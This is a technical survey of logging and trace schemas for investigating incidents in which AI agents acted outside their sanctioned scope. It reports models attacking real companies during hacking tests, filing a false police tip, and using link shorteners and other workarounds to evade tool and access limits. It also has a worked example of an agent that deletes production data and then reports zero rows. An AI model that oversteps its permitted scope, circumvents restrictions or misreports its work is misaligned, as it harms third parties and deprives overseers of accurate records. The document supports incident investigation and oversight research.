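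The same guidance recommends that prompts give instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of making claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the claim is false, the model has a reason to treat real systems as simulated. An instruction remains valid whatever the network settings are, and investigators can check the model's actions against it. None of the prompts in the four incidents stated which systems were in scope.

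Like the network, the running time of the research model's target differed from what was intended. The target was set to run for only 24 hours, although the runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. When the target shut down, the model searched for it and ended up on the public internet.

Opus 4.6 made its target unreachable by giving it an IP address that another machine was using. It recognised that the task was impossible and tried to end it with a command, which failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. It tried to give up seven more times. If the harness had recorded each failed attempt to stop as an event, counting those events could have drawn attention to this run in January. A log of when each target was up would have been similarly simple to keep, and would have shown which runs left the model with nothing legitimate to attack.

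### Runs with permission to use the internet

A field that records whether a run had internet access doesn't help to find incidents in runs that were meant to have it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models with internet access deliberately turned on. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. The field's value would have been "open" for all 122 runs, so an investigator would need the list of permitted targets and a log of what each run contacted.

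AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, then had to search its past transcripts, as Anthropic did. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups milder cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. The last kind is easy to miss in a log that records only the requested address, because that address belongs to the shortening service. The fetch tool would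 also need to record the final address after any redirects.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages on 18 July, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

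Most of the delay seems to have been in detection. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, Anthropic discovered it less than three weeks before the notice, and after publishing the results of the 481-million-transcript search. The search may not have included this run, or the reviewing model may not have flagged it because one false form is much less severe than a break-in.

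The site that received the tip had a record of it from the first day, but the police had no reason to connect a spam tip with Anthropic. In Anthropic's own logs, the useful field would have been one showing whether a request only read a page or sent something to it. The browser tool has to record this, because web traffic is normally encrypted and an ordinary network log contains only the site's address. A daily list of the forms that agents submitted to outside sites might have been short enough for a person to check, and a murder tip line would have stood out.

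Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This should prevent tests from producing more cases like the police tip, but some of the October cases came from internal use, where staff may need agents that can browse.

### Resampling

Once a search has found a harmful run, investigators usually want to know why the model acted as it did. The model's own reasoning does not reliably explain this. In July, Anthropic largely accepted the reasoning and wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had said.

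Much of the new evidence came from resampling, or rerunning a model many times from a chosen point in a transcript, with or without changes to the evidence it has seen. Suppose that in the staging run the harness had cut the labels "staging" and "production" from the list of databases. An investigator could load everything the model had received before model call 2 and sample the call 100 times, then restore the labels and sample it another 100 times. If the model chose production in 50 of the unedited reruns but only 3 of the edited ones, the missing labels were probably the main cause. The transcript already shows what happened, so the reruns are used to estimate how likely it was and what would have changed it.

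Resampling requires more than an ordinary trace contains:

- The exact context, including the model's earlier reasoning and any summary that replaced older messages. The Mythos 5 run was summarised twice, and after the second time the share of its answers that acknowledged possible real-world harm jumped from near zero to about 40%.
- The same model checkpoint. A public model name would not be enough for the January incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6.
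- The tool definitions, since a model with different tools may make different calls.
- The sampling settings, such as the temperature, because they affect how often the model makes each choice.
- A stand-in for the environment, for any rerun that goes beyond the model's next action. Nobody can attack the real company again, so Anthropic had another Claude model write the tool results.

Few outsiders can meet these requirements. Claude Code's telemetry leaves out the model's thinking, so a customer can't rebuild the exact context from it. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study, but according to iTnews, the model itself is available only by invitation.

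The main results were these:

| Model and starting point | Change to the transcript | What happened in the reruns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5, about to commit to uploading the package | Signs that the network was real | 88% said the target might be real, up from about 11%, but about 45% still acted outside the test network, as before |
| Mythos 5, the same experiment | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | None used the original route to upload the package, but 22% looked for a simulated way to do it |
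| Mythos 5, near its harmful actions | A reminder of which systems were in scope | 90% stopped if the reminder came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier and 0% without it |
| Opus 4.7, attacking the real company | None | 69% engaged with the company's system |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% engaged |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the site forbidding access | 23% engaged, nearly all only reading |
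| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% engaged |
| Research model, where it recognised a real company | None | 5.5% stopped within ten actions |
| Research model | A fictitious company name | 0% stopped |
| Research model | An inserted thought that the situation was real | 100% stopped |

These results suggest different remedies for different models. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more evidence made no difference, but it mostly backed off when given signs that it lacked permission. A clear statement of scope in the prompt would probably have prevented much of the damage. Mythos 5 is more worrying because it carried on after acknowledging that the target might be real. The scope reminder also lost its effect on it within a few turns, so a single sentence at the start of a run with nearly 1,900 actions might not have stopped it.

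In most reruns from the same point, the research model continued the attack instead of stopping. This overturned part of the July report, which had treated the model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign about newer models. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance of stopping would reach 50% after about 120 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they are strongly correlated, the attack could have continued indefinitely.

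If the true rate is 5.5%, an investigator who makes only 20 reruns could easily see no stops, and would need 53 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Edits also need a control. When Anthropic inserted a neutral thought into the research model's reasoning, the share of reruns that stopped rose from 5.5% to 14%. Some of the effect of the stronger thoughts may therefore come from inserting any thought, but that can't explain a jump to 100%.

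Anthropic lists other weaknesses. The simulated tool results can't perfectly match the original environment, and a rerun that starts halfway through an attack includes the earlier harmful actions, which may encourage the model to continue. AI graders classified most of the outputs, and staff could not check them all. Anthropic is therefore more confident in differences between conditions than in any single rate.

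Anthropic also had newer models continue the old transcripts. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 itself declined to proceed about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 100%. But in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. Anthropic then ran simulated exercises from the beginning, with an automated tester trying to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. Opus 5's result at one point in another model's transcript therefore poorly predicted its behaviour over a whole run.

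## Experiments on how much missing trace data costs diagnosis

After a real incident, nobody can tell how much one more log field would have helped the investigation. Researchers can measure this on test runs by hiding part of each trace and counting how many more diagnoses are wrong. Most of these experiments study failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. They show that recording what each agent received helps diagnosis a lot, and that language models often blame the wrong step even with a complete trace.

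### Who&When

Most of this research starts from Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). In each run, a team of agents tried to answer a question that required work such as web research and reading files. CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team for each question, produced 126 of the runs, and Magentic-One, a fixed team of five agents, produced the other 58.

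The benchmark defines the cause of a failure as the earliest decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts judged this by reading the logs, without running the corrected versions, which took them about 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels before discussing them.

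Each entry contains the question and the full conversation between the agents. The CaptainAgent entries also include the agents' system prompts and tools. The entries omit the exact input to each model call, so a reader can see what an agent wrote at step 12 but not which earlier messages it had received.

The best methods using GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in only 14.2%. CaptainAgent's runs have at most ten steps, so a random guess finds the right step 19% of the time. GPT-4o did worse than random guessing on these runs when given the whole log at once.

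Some of the labels are also doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs ended in the same crash, which appears in the raw logs. The model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others, and in 25 of these runs the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators blamed the orchestrator in four of those 25 runs and another agent in the other 21. An agent may well have made a mistake earlier in some of these runs, but the annotators' instructions required them to pick an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake, so they could not blame the harness.

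### TraceElephant

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that for at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, published in April 2026, also includes the agents' inputs.

To capture them, the researchers put a proxy between each system and its model, which saved every request and response, including any tool calls and results in the traffic. Each trace contains the following:

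| Part of the trace | Fields |
| --- | --- |
| Whole run | Task, system name, agents' prompts and tools, system architecture (a description and the source code) |
| Input to each step | Step number, agent, everything the agent received |
| Output of each step | The response and, if the agent used a tool, the tool's name, arguments, output and status |

Each trace also comes with a runnable copy of the system. The researchers recorded 380 runs, of which 220 failed: 91 from Magentic-One, 85 from CaptainAgent and 44 from SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single agent that fixes software bugs, so the "agent" to blame for its failures is a component such as the planner.

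Chen and colleagues compared five methods, using GPT-4o for the main results. These are averages across the three systems:

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Right step without the task's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the whole trace at once | 62.2% | 28.1% | 22.7% |
| Repeatedly choose the half that contains the error | 38.9% | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first error | 60.9% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
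| Use an agent that looks up individual steps | 65.9% | 30.3% | 26.1% |
| Use the same agent, and rerun parts of the task | 66.7% | 33.3% | 27.6% |

In the first two columns of results, the method has the correct answer to the task or, for a software bug, the test results. An investigator often has neither, so the last column is more realistic.

The researchers then removed fields from the traces. For the agent that looks up steps, the results were:

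| Trace | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without the whole-run fields | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Removing inputs lowers step accuracy the most, by 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for the whole-run fields. Removing both lowers it by 13 points rather than the combined 18, probably because the two overlap, since an agent's input usually includes its instructions.

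Chen and colleagues report that full traces improve diagnosis by up to 76%, but this is a relative figure. In 100 failed runs, a complete trace leads to the right step about 30 times instead of 17. The annotators also worked from complete traces, which may favour a method that has the same information. I still expect most of the gap to be real, since it appears for both methods they tested this way.

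Even the thinnest of these traces holds more than an OpenTelemetry trace with default settings, because it keeps the text of every response.

### One failure, three diagnoses

TraceElephant assigns blame to the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it two steps later. The verifier is at fault if its job was to catch such errors, because the run could still have recovered until the verifier missed this one.

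With some invented details, the outputs could look like this:

```
step 4   search agent    "The ferry runs on Sundays."       (false)
step 5   orchestrator    "Verifier, please check the plan."
step 6   verifier        "The plan is correct."
```

From the outputs alone, the natural diagnosis is that the search agent caused the failure at step 4.

Adding the agents' configuration shows that the verifier was instructed to check every timetable in the plan against the operator's website. The decisive failure then moves to step 6, and the obvious fix is to improve the verifier.

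Finally, adding the inputs to the trace shows that the orchestrator had shortened the plan before passing it on, and that the version the verifier received did not include the ferry. The verifier was right to approve that version. The decisive failure is now at step 5, and improving the verifier would not have prevented it.

### What rerunning the system added

The rerun method starts with up to three suspected steps. For each one, it replays the run to that point, edits the agent's input to steer it away from the suspected mistake, and checks whether the next three steps go as expected. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more runs out of 220. That gain is small given the effort of keeping a runnable copy of every system, but the method made only limited use of reruns and never checked whether the corrected run went on to complete the task.

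*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reruns are necessary anyway, because someone who only reads a transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside the failure. But it adds that none of the replay methods it reviewed, including TraceElephant, reports how closely its replays match the original runs.

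In their own experiment, they saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each state and continued the runs. The five copies always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Saving that position removed every difference.

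An investigator who compared only the restored copies would have concluded that the replay was faithful. The experiment used a fixed script instead of a model, and the final grade never changed, so it doesn't show how much such differences would affect diagnosing a real agent.

### Runtime faults in Langfuse traces

Many failures begin outside the agents, for example when a tool stops responding. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (August 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues deliberately caused such faults in five applications, including one that writes and runs SQL queries. They placed interceptors between the agents and their tools, models, safety checks and fellow agents. The resulting benchmark, AgentChaosBench, has 25 runs with each of ten faults and another 25 with no fault.

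The researchers recorded all 275 runs with Langfuse and removed anything that would reveal the injected fault. Each span kept its identifier, type, name, status, start time and duration, along with filtered inputs and outputs. The median trace was about 108,000 tokens long and the longest about 638,000, too long for most of the detector models. The main tests therefore used a compact version with one line per span, which gave each span's duration, output size, number of identical calls and a short preview of the output.

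The detectors were four Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and the much larger DeepSeek-v4-pro. They chose from the ten faults and "no fault", so random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. The Qwen models named the right fault in 14% to 19% of the faulty runs, and DeepSeek did so in 25%. The detectors' first choice of component was right in 20% to 31% of runs, and they got both the fault and the component right in 8% to 22%.

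The averages hide large differences between faults. This table shows how often DeepSeek included the right fault among its top three guesses:

| Injected fault | Sign in the trace | Found, out of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool fails | Error status | 24 |
| Call to another agent times out | Timeout error | 23 |
| Tool responds slowly | Extra 15 seconds on a short span | 11 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | Different recipient from the normal run | 10 |
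| Another agent responds slowly | Extra 15 seconds, often hidden by normal variation | 7 |
| Tool output is corrupted | Different content from the normal run | 4 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | Different tool from the normal run | 3 |
| Agent repeats a call | At least three identical calls | 2 |
| Safety check is bypassed | A "pass" that should have been a "block" | 1 |
| Oversized response fills the model's context | Output at least 1.3 times its normal size | 0 |

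Some of the low scores have causes other than missing data. The compact trace includes a count of identical calls, so a one-line rule could flag most of the repeated calls that DeepSeek missed. The researchers left rule-based detectors for future work. DeepSeek was also less accurate with the full traces (22%) than with the compact ones (25%), at more than eight times the cost.

Several faults are visible only to someone who knows what a normal run looks like. Adding a fault-free run of the same task raised Qwen3-14B's top-three score by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and by 35 for slow tools. A company rarely has a second run of the same task, but it could record each tool's usual duration and output size without content capture.

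The bypassed safety check stayed almost impossible to find, even with the normal run for comparison, because the interceptor replaced the check's verdict with "pass", and a forged pass looks the same as a real one. The paper defines the fault as letting through a request that the check should have blocked, but it also says that the check passed the same harmless input in the normal run. If so, the bypass didn't change the outcome in those cases, and missing it is weak evidence against the detectors.

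For a request that does break a rule, a second record would solve the problem. Suppose the SQL application allows only queries that read data, and the agent writes a DELETE:

```
log kept by the safety check    rule: read-only    verdict: block
agent's trace                                      verdict: pass
```

An investigator with only the agent's trace would conclude that the check had approved the DELETE and would look for a mistake in the check's rules. The first line shows that the rule worked and that something changed the verdict before it reached the agent.

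### Removing one kind of field at a time

Stronger models diagnose faults much better than weaker ones when traces are complete. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 216 faulty runs and 96 clean ones in which agents had to update a particular record. In a faulty run, one component selects a reference to the wrong record, and a later step uses it to change that record. The mistake resembles the choice of app-db-2 in the staging run. With complete traces, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each found the step with the original mistake in 97% of the faulty runs, while Qwen 3.7 Max, the weakest of five models, found it in 34%.

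The researchers then kept only the fields that map directly onto general OpenTelemetry or OpenInference attributes. The models could still tell almost perfectly whether a run had failed, but they found the right step at most 0.5% of the time, nearly always picking the step where the damage appeared instead. Both standards can also hold message text, so this result applies to sparse traces, not to all traces that follow the standards.

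Removing only the record of which reference each component had selected reduced step accuracy to zero for every model. The benchmark's design partly guarantees a sharp drop, because the faulty runs come in pairs that differ only in where the wrong selection happened. Without that record, no model could be expected to get more than half of these runs right.

A test on TraceElephant's runs, whose failures arose naturally, is therefore more convincing. When Zhu and Pu blanked out all the content, step accuracy fell to zero, from 10% to 24% depending on the model. Even with the content, the scores were lower than GPT-4o's in the original study, perhaps because Zhu and Pu shortened each request to 3,000 characters.

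They also tested whether models admit that a trace is insufficient. They showed the models pairs of identical traces with different causes, along with an instruction to say so if the evidence didn't identify a single cause. On the more detailed of these traces, the models named a cause anyway at these rates:

| Model | With the basic instruction | When also told to rule out other causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
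| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

*From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) found the same tendency in a different benchmark. In 15 of the benchmark's 100 traces, the researchers' procedure could not identify any evidence of a cause, but the diagnostic agents almost always named a cause anyway. A company that gives a model traces with missing fields may therefore receive a confident but unsupported explanation.

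A model can be more cautious when the record clearly contains too little information. In *D²ACCI* (2026), a study of agent memory, GPT-4o labelled the causes of 60 failures. When it had only the final answers and scores, it marked 36 as unresolved. Its labels also agreed less with the reference labels, with a kappa of 0.26, compared with 0.57 when it had full traces.

### How far this applies to real incidents

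These experiments measure only how much a field helps in finding the mistaken step. Of the seven questions about the staging run, they mainly concern what the model saw and what it requested. None of them measures the effect of not knowing which credential an agent used, whether a person approved the action or how many rows it deleted.

A field that adds little in a benchmark can be essential after an accident. In TelemetrySuffBench, removing tool inputs and state changes left step accuracy between 81% and 100%, and four of the five models did at least as well without them. The mistake in that benchmark is always a wrong selection, which the trace records in its own field. In the staging run, however, the tool's arguments show that the DELETE went to production.

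Investigators also don't always know whether a run failed. Every run in Who&When and TraceElephant failed, whereas Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts for incidents that nobody had reported. AgentChaosBench includes 25 clean runs, and Qwen3-14B correctly identified 24 of them as clean. If it wrongly flagged 4% of clean runs in general, a search of 10,000 runs containing three bad ones would produce about 400 false alarms. The true rate could be quite different, because the test included so few clean runs.

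Real runs are often longer as well. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. Using the same model, five existing methods found the right step in 30% to 36% of the Who&When runs but in only 3% to 13% of the LongRCA Bench runs. A new method that picks out suspicious steps and then checks the instructions behind them reached 24% on the longer runs. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so length may not explain the whole difference. The Mythos 5 incident was much longer than these runs, with nearly 1,900 actions.

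The right answer is often debatable. TraceElephant's annotators agreed fairly well before discussion, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.72 on the choice of agent and 0.64 on the choice of step. On the longer runs of LongRCA Bench, pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found low agreement when three experts could mark as many steps as they liked in 289 failed runs. All three marked the same step in only 16% of cases, and 56% of the marked steps were chosen by just one expert. The researchers argue that many failures have several reasonable explanations. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

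This makes a score like 30% hard to interpret, since some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible. It matters less when comparing full and partial traces, because both are scored against the same labels. An incident report would be more honest if it ranked the contributing steps instead of blaming a single step.

The diagnosis would also be more useful with evidence that people could check. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) annotated 170 failed runs from 11 settings, including incident management, which is closer to real operations than answering research questions. Their tool derives rules that a run should have followed, checks each step against them and logs every violation with the evidence for it. A model then uses this log to choose the critical step. An investigator who disagrees with the model's choice can check the individual violations if the trace recorded the necessary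 fields.

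## Research schemas designed for auditing

A trace of the staging run shows that the agent listed the databases and then sent a DELETE to app-db-2. It doesn't show whether something in the list made the agent choose app-db-2. Auditors often need causal links like this, and several research schemas from 2026 try to record them. Software can observe only some of them during the run, so someone has to infer the rest afterwards or rely on the agent's own account.

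### Observed, inferred and declared links

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, survey 71 works on tracing what agents did and what evidence they had. They define nine relations that a record can contain. In the staging run, with a saved note added for one of them, these would be:

| Relation | Example | How to establish it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | Model call 2 received the list of databases | Observed by the harness |
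| Generate | `list_databases` produced the list | Observed by the harness |
| Update | A new note about app-db-2 replaced an old one | Observed if the store keeps versions, otherwise inferred |
| Trigger | The timeout caused the repeat | Observed if the harness started the step, inferred if the model chose it |
| Depend on | With a different list, the agent would have chosen another database | Inferred, for example by rerunning the step |
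| Derive | The name `app-db-2` in the DELETE came from the list | Inferred, or declared by the agent |
| Support | "0 rows" is a good reason to report that no accounts matched | Inferred or declared |
| Contradict | The database log shows 4,812 matching rows, and the report says there were none | Inferred or declared |
| Invalidate | After someone finds the log entry, nobody should rely on the report | Inferred or declared |

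Declared links are those that the agent itself reports, such as citations in its answer. Wang and colleagues consider them the weakest kind of link because a model can cite a passage that doesn't support its claim.

The support link in the staging run is correct even though the report is false. The link means only that the evidence, if true, is a good reason to believe the claim. Even when every claim has support, an auditor still has to check the evidence against something outside the agent's record.

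Most existing logs leave these links out. For example, a log may show that an agent read a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page or from the user. The source of the address could determine whether the email was an attack. Wang and colleagues also list 25 benchmark and dataset entries, none of which tests the whole chain from evidence through tools and memory to the final action. They chose and coded the works without an independent second coder, so they may have missed exceptions.

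More detailed logging would not supply the missing causal links. When a harness resends the whole conversation with every request, each model call is linked to everything before it, so the observed links provide almost no evidence of which result mattered. To find out, an investigator has to change one item and rerun the step. A run of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs of an earlier and a later step. Because model outputs vary between runs, each pair needs repeated tests, and testing each one 20 times would take 99,000 reruns. An investigator can realistically test only a few suspected links, as Anthropic did when it resampled its hacking incidents.

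Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging at the step level and using the remaining resources to make steps rerunnable and to establish a fixed procedure for judging support. This seems right, provided that the log includes each step's full content, because a token count is not enough to rerun a step.

### Memory reads and writes

Many agents save notes in one session and read them in another, so a mistake can originate weeks before the accident. Suppose an agent reads an outdated wiki page in November and saves the note "app-db-2 is the staging copy". In December it reads the note and sends the DELETE. With content capture on, the December trace could contain the note but not its source.

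For each write to memory, Wang and colleagues recommend recording the source, the time, the agent that wrote the note, the supporting evidence and how the agent transformed it. For each read, they recommend recording the query, the notes it returned, whether those notes were still valid, and which later claims or actions they influenced. A memory store can easily record most of these fields, but a note's influence on later claims or actions has to be inferred, like any other dependence.

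All seven memory systems in the comparison at least partly support tracing writes and reads. None fully handles conflicts between notes or checks notes against evidence. Security tools that follow the flow of untrusted information do better on both, but they track how the current run uses a note rather than the note's history.

A record of reads would also let an investigator who finds a bad note identify the other runs that received it. If the store overwrites the note with a corrected version, the investigator may be unable to determine what text those runs received.

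### Recording the agent's reasons

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, propose a Python package that records an agent's reasoning alongside its actions. They define logging as a function:

L(S : E : C) → R

*S* is the type of record, called a surface, *E* is the content of the event, *C* is its metadata, and *R* is the resulting record. *R* should follow the schema, preserve the order of events, match what the agent did, and be usable by other tools, but the definition doesn't guarantee any of these design goals.

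Every record has an identifier, a timestamp, the agent's name, a level, and trace and span identifiers. The other fields depend on the surface:

| Surface | Where the data comes from | Main fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational | Wrappers around the agent's public methods | Method, status, duration, summaries of the arguments and result |
| Cognitive | Text in the model's responses | Excerpts of thoughts, plans and reflections, the model, token counts |
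| Contextual | OpenTelemetry's automatic recorders for web, database and cache libraries | Type of operation, source, summaries of the query and response, provenance |

Each wrapper writes a start event, runs the method, and writes a completion or error event. If the process dies halfway through, the start event can still show what it was doing. The contextual records can include the number of rows a query affected. In the staging run, AgentTrace could record both DELETE attempts if the SQL tool ran inside the agent's process. It would still lack the figure of 4,812, and the summaries could omit the condition that selected the rows.

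To record reasoning, the wrapper looks for a marked section in the method's output, logs it, and returns the answer without it. This could change the run if a later step normally reads the plan in that section, because that step would no longer receive the plan. A safer recorder would copy the section and return the original output.

The paper reports no experiments. It claims minimal overhead but doesn't measure it, and it doesn't test whether the cognitive records help anyone find a fault.

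AlSayyad and colleagues say the cognitive surface captures the agent's internal deliberations, but they don't discuss whether the recorded reasons caused the actions. Wang and colleagues classify links based on stated reasons as "declared", because the reasoning is text the model produced, not an observation of the computation behind its output. A model may act on a note that it never mentions. Anthropic's first explanation of its models' attacks relied too heavily on the models' stated reasons.

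Stated reasons are still worth keeping, as the Hugging Face investigation showed. In the staging run, a thought such as "app-db-2 must be the staging copy" would give the investigator a specific hypothesis to test by resampling. With Codex, however, the only readable reasoning a user-side recorder could save is a summary.

### Linking claims to stored evidence

A reviewer often starts with a claim in the agent's final answer and works backwards. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool for this that runs alongside an unmodified Codex session.

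LEDGER's lowest layer consists of trace records, which a program extracts from the transcript by fixed rules. They cover the session's settings, visible messages, tool calls and results, the start and end of turns, and any reasoning summaries. Each record links to its original row. LEDGER also records missing or unrecognised rows, so a change in Codex's transcript format should leave a visible gap.

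LEDGER collects this data through six Codex hooks, which run at the start of a session, when the user submits a prompt, before and after a tool call, when permission is requested, and at the end of a turn. Each hook adds its data to an event log and updates LEDGER's copy of the transcript. The transcript is the main source because, as Kim and colleagues explain, hooks may not cover every way of running a tool.

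According to *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex's tool hooks matched only shell commands before version 0.124, released in April. That version extended the hooks to Model Context Protocol tools and `apply_patch`, which edits files. If an earlier version had sent the staging DELETE through a Model Context Protocol server, the tool hooks would not have recorded it.

Vaughan (2026) reports in *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* that Codex had eleven hook events by August. LEDGER's published configuration doesn't use five of them, which cover subagents, the shortening of long conversations and the end of a session. A hook that runs before Codex shortens a conversation would be particularly useful, since it could save the full context.

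A configuration setting can also disable a hook. According to OpenAI's documentation in May, Codex skipped any hook with `async: true`, an option meant to let the agent continue while the hook runs. A team that used it to keep logging from slowing the agent would have recorded nothing through that hook. Codex version 0.148 added support for the option.

An investigator can check the two sources against each other. If an agent with shell access deleted a tool call from the transcript, LEDGER's next copy could be missing it too, but the hook log might still contain it. This check is limited because both sources come from Codex and may be stored on the same machine.

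A language model builds two more layers above the trace records. It first groups records into evidence nodes, such as a command with its output, a patch or a plot. It then groups these into phases of work, such as inspecting data, making changes, running checks and stating a conclusion. Finally, it adds links of six possible types: *frames*, *uses*, *produces*, *informs*, *checked_by* and *supports*. A reviewer can follow the *supports* links from a claim to a file, and from there to the original records.

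Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two sessions with GPT-5.5. In the first, the agent analysed hourly air-quality data. Its script failed because an optional software package was missing, so the agent repaired it and ran it again. The graph linked the reported daily pattern to the plot and tables, and linked those to the failed run, the repair and the successful run.

In the second example, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, that finds a shortest path through a given sequence of points. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and wrote another test. The final code contains both changes in one function, but the graph of the run shows which test covered which behaviour. This is more useful than a closing message stating only that the tests passed.

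These examples show that the links can be useful, but not how often they are correct. Kim and colleagues report no user study or accuracy score. Both sessions ended with working results, so they don't test whether reviewers would notice an unsupported claim. A better test would plant false claims in some sessions and compare reviewers who have the graph with reviewers who have only the transcript.

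The links are also a model's interpretation. Kim and colleagues accept that they may be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong", and treat the graph as an aid to review. The interface lets reviewers inspect the original records and a log of the model calls that built the graph, which is a good safeguard against wrong links. Missing links are harder to notice. LEDGER identifies files from commands and their output, so if a script changes three files and prints only "done", the graph may omit all three.

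For future versions, Kim and colleagues propose recording file changes directly, showing how each link was produced, and rebuilding the same graph several times to see whether the links stay the same. Showing how each link was produced should probably come first, because reviewers need to know which links a program observed and which a model inferred before they can decide what to check.

### Keeping the structure without the text

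Companies may want to share the record of an agent team's run without sharing prompts or customer data. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a schema that allows this. The schema is mainly for training and comparing teams of agents, but it records much of what an investigator would want to know about delegation.

Zhang defines a trace as a graph, *G* = (*V*, *E*, ℓ<sub>V</sub>, ℓ<sub>E</sub>). *V* is the set of events and *E* the set of links, or edges, between them. The label ℓ<sub>V</sub> gives each event an agent, a role and some content, and ℓ<sub>E</sub> gives each edge a type. The machine-readable version requires a trace identifier, a task identifier, events, edges, rewards and costs. It has ten event types:

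- `orchestrator_decision`, `spawn` and `despawn` record how a coordinating agent manages the others.
- `message`, `return` and `aggregate` record how agents exchange and combine results.
- `tool_call` and `tool_result` record the use of tools.
- `human_intervention` and `safety_event` record interventions by people and safety-related events.

Edges can represent order in time, causation, spawning, messages, tool dependencies, returned results, aggregation or the flow of a safety problem. If a coordinator had delegated the staging task to another agent, part of the trace could look like this, in simplified form:

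```
e1  orchestrator_decision  coordinator
e2  spawn                  coordinator
e3  tool_call              cleaner       content_ref: store/81
e4  tool_result            cleaner       content_ref: store/82
e5  return                 cleaner       content_ref: store/83

e1 → e2  spawn      e3 → e4  tool dependency      e4 → e5  temporal
```

`content_ref` points to text kept elsewhere, like OpenTelemetry's option for external storage. Someone without access to that text could still see who delegated the work, how many tool calls followed and whether a person intervened. They couldn't see that the tool call was a DELETE or which database it reached.

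Zhang intends the schema to hold the minimum needed to recompute five measures of how well a team works. Without the text, this seems possible for only some of them:

| Measure | What remains possible after redaction |
| --- | --- |
| Speed-up from working in parallel | Recomputable from timings, if someone also ran the task serially |
| Share of tokens spent on coordination | Recomputable, if the costs separate coordination from other work |
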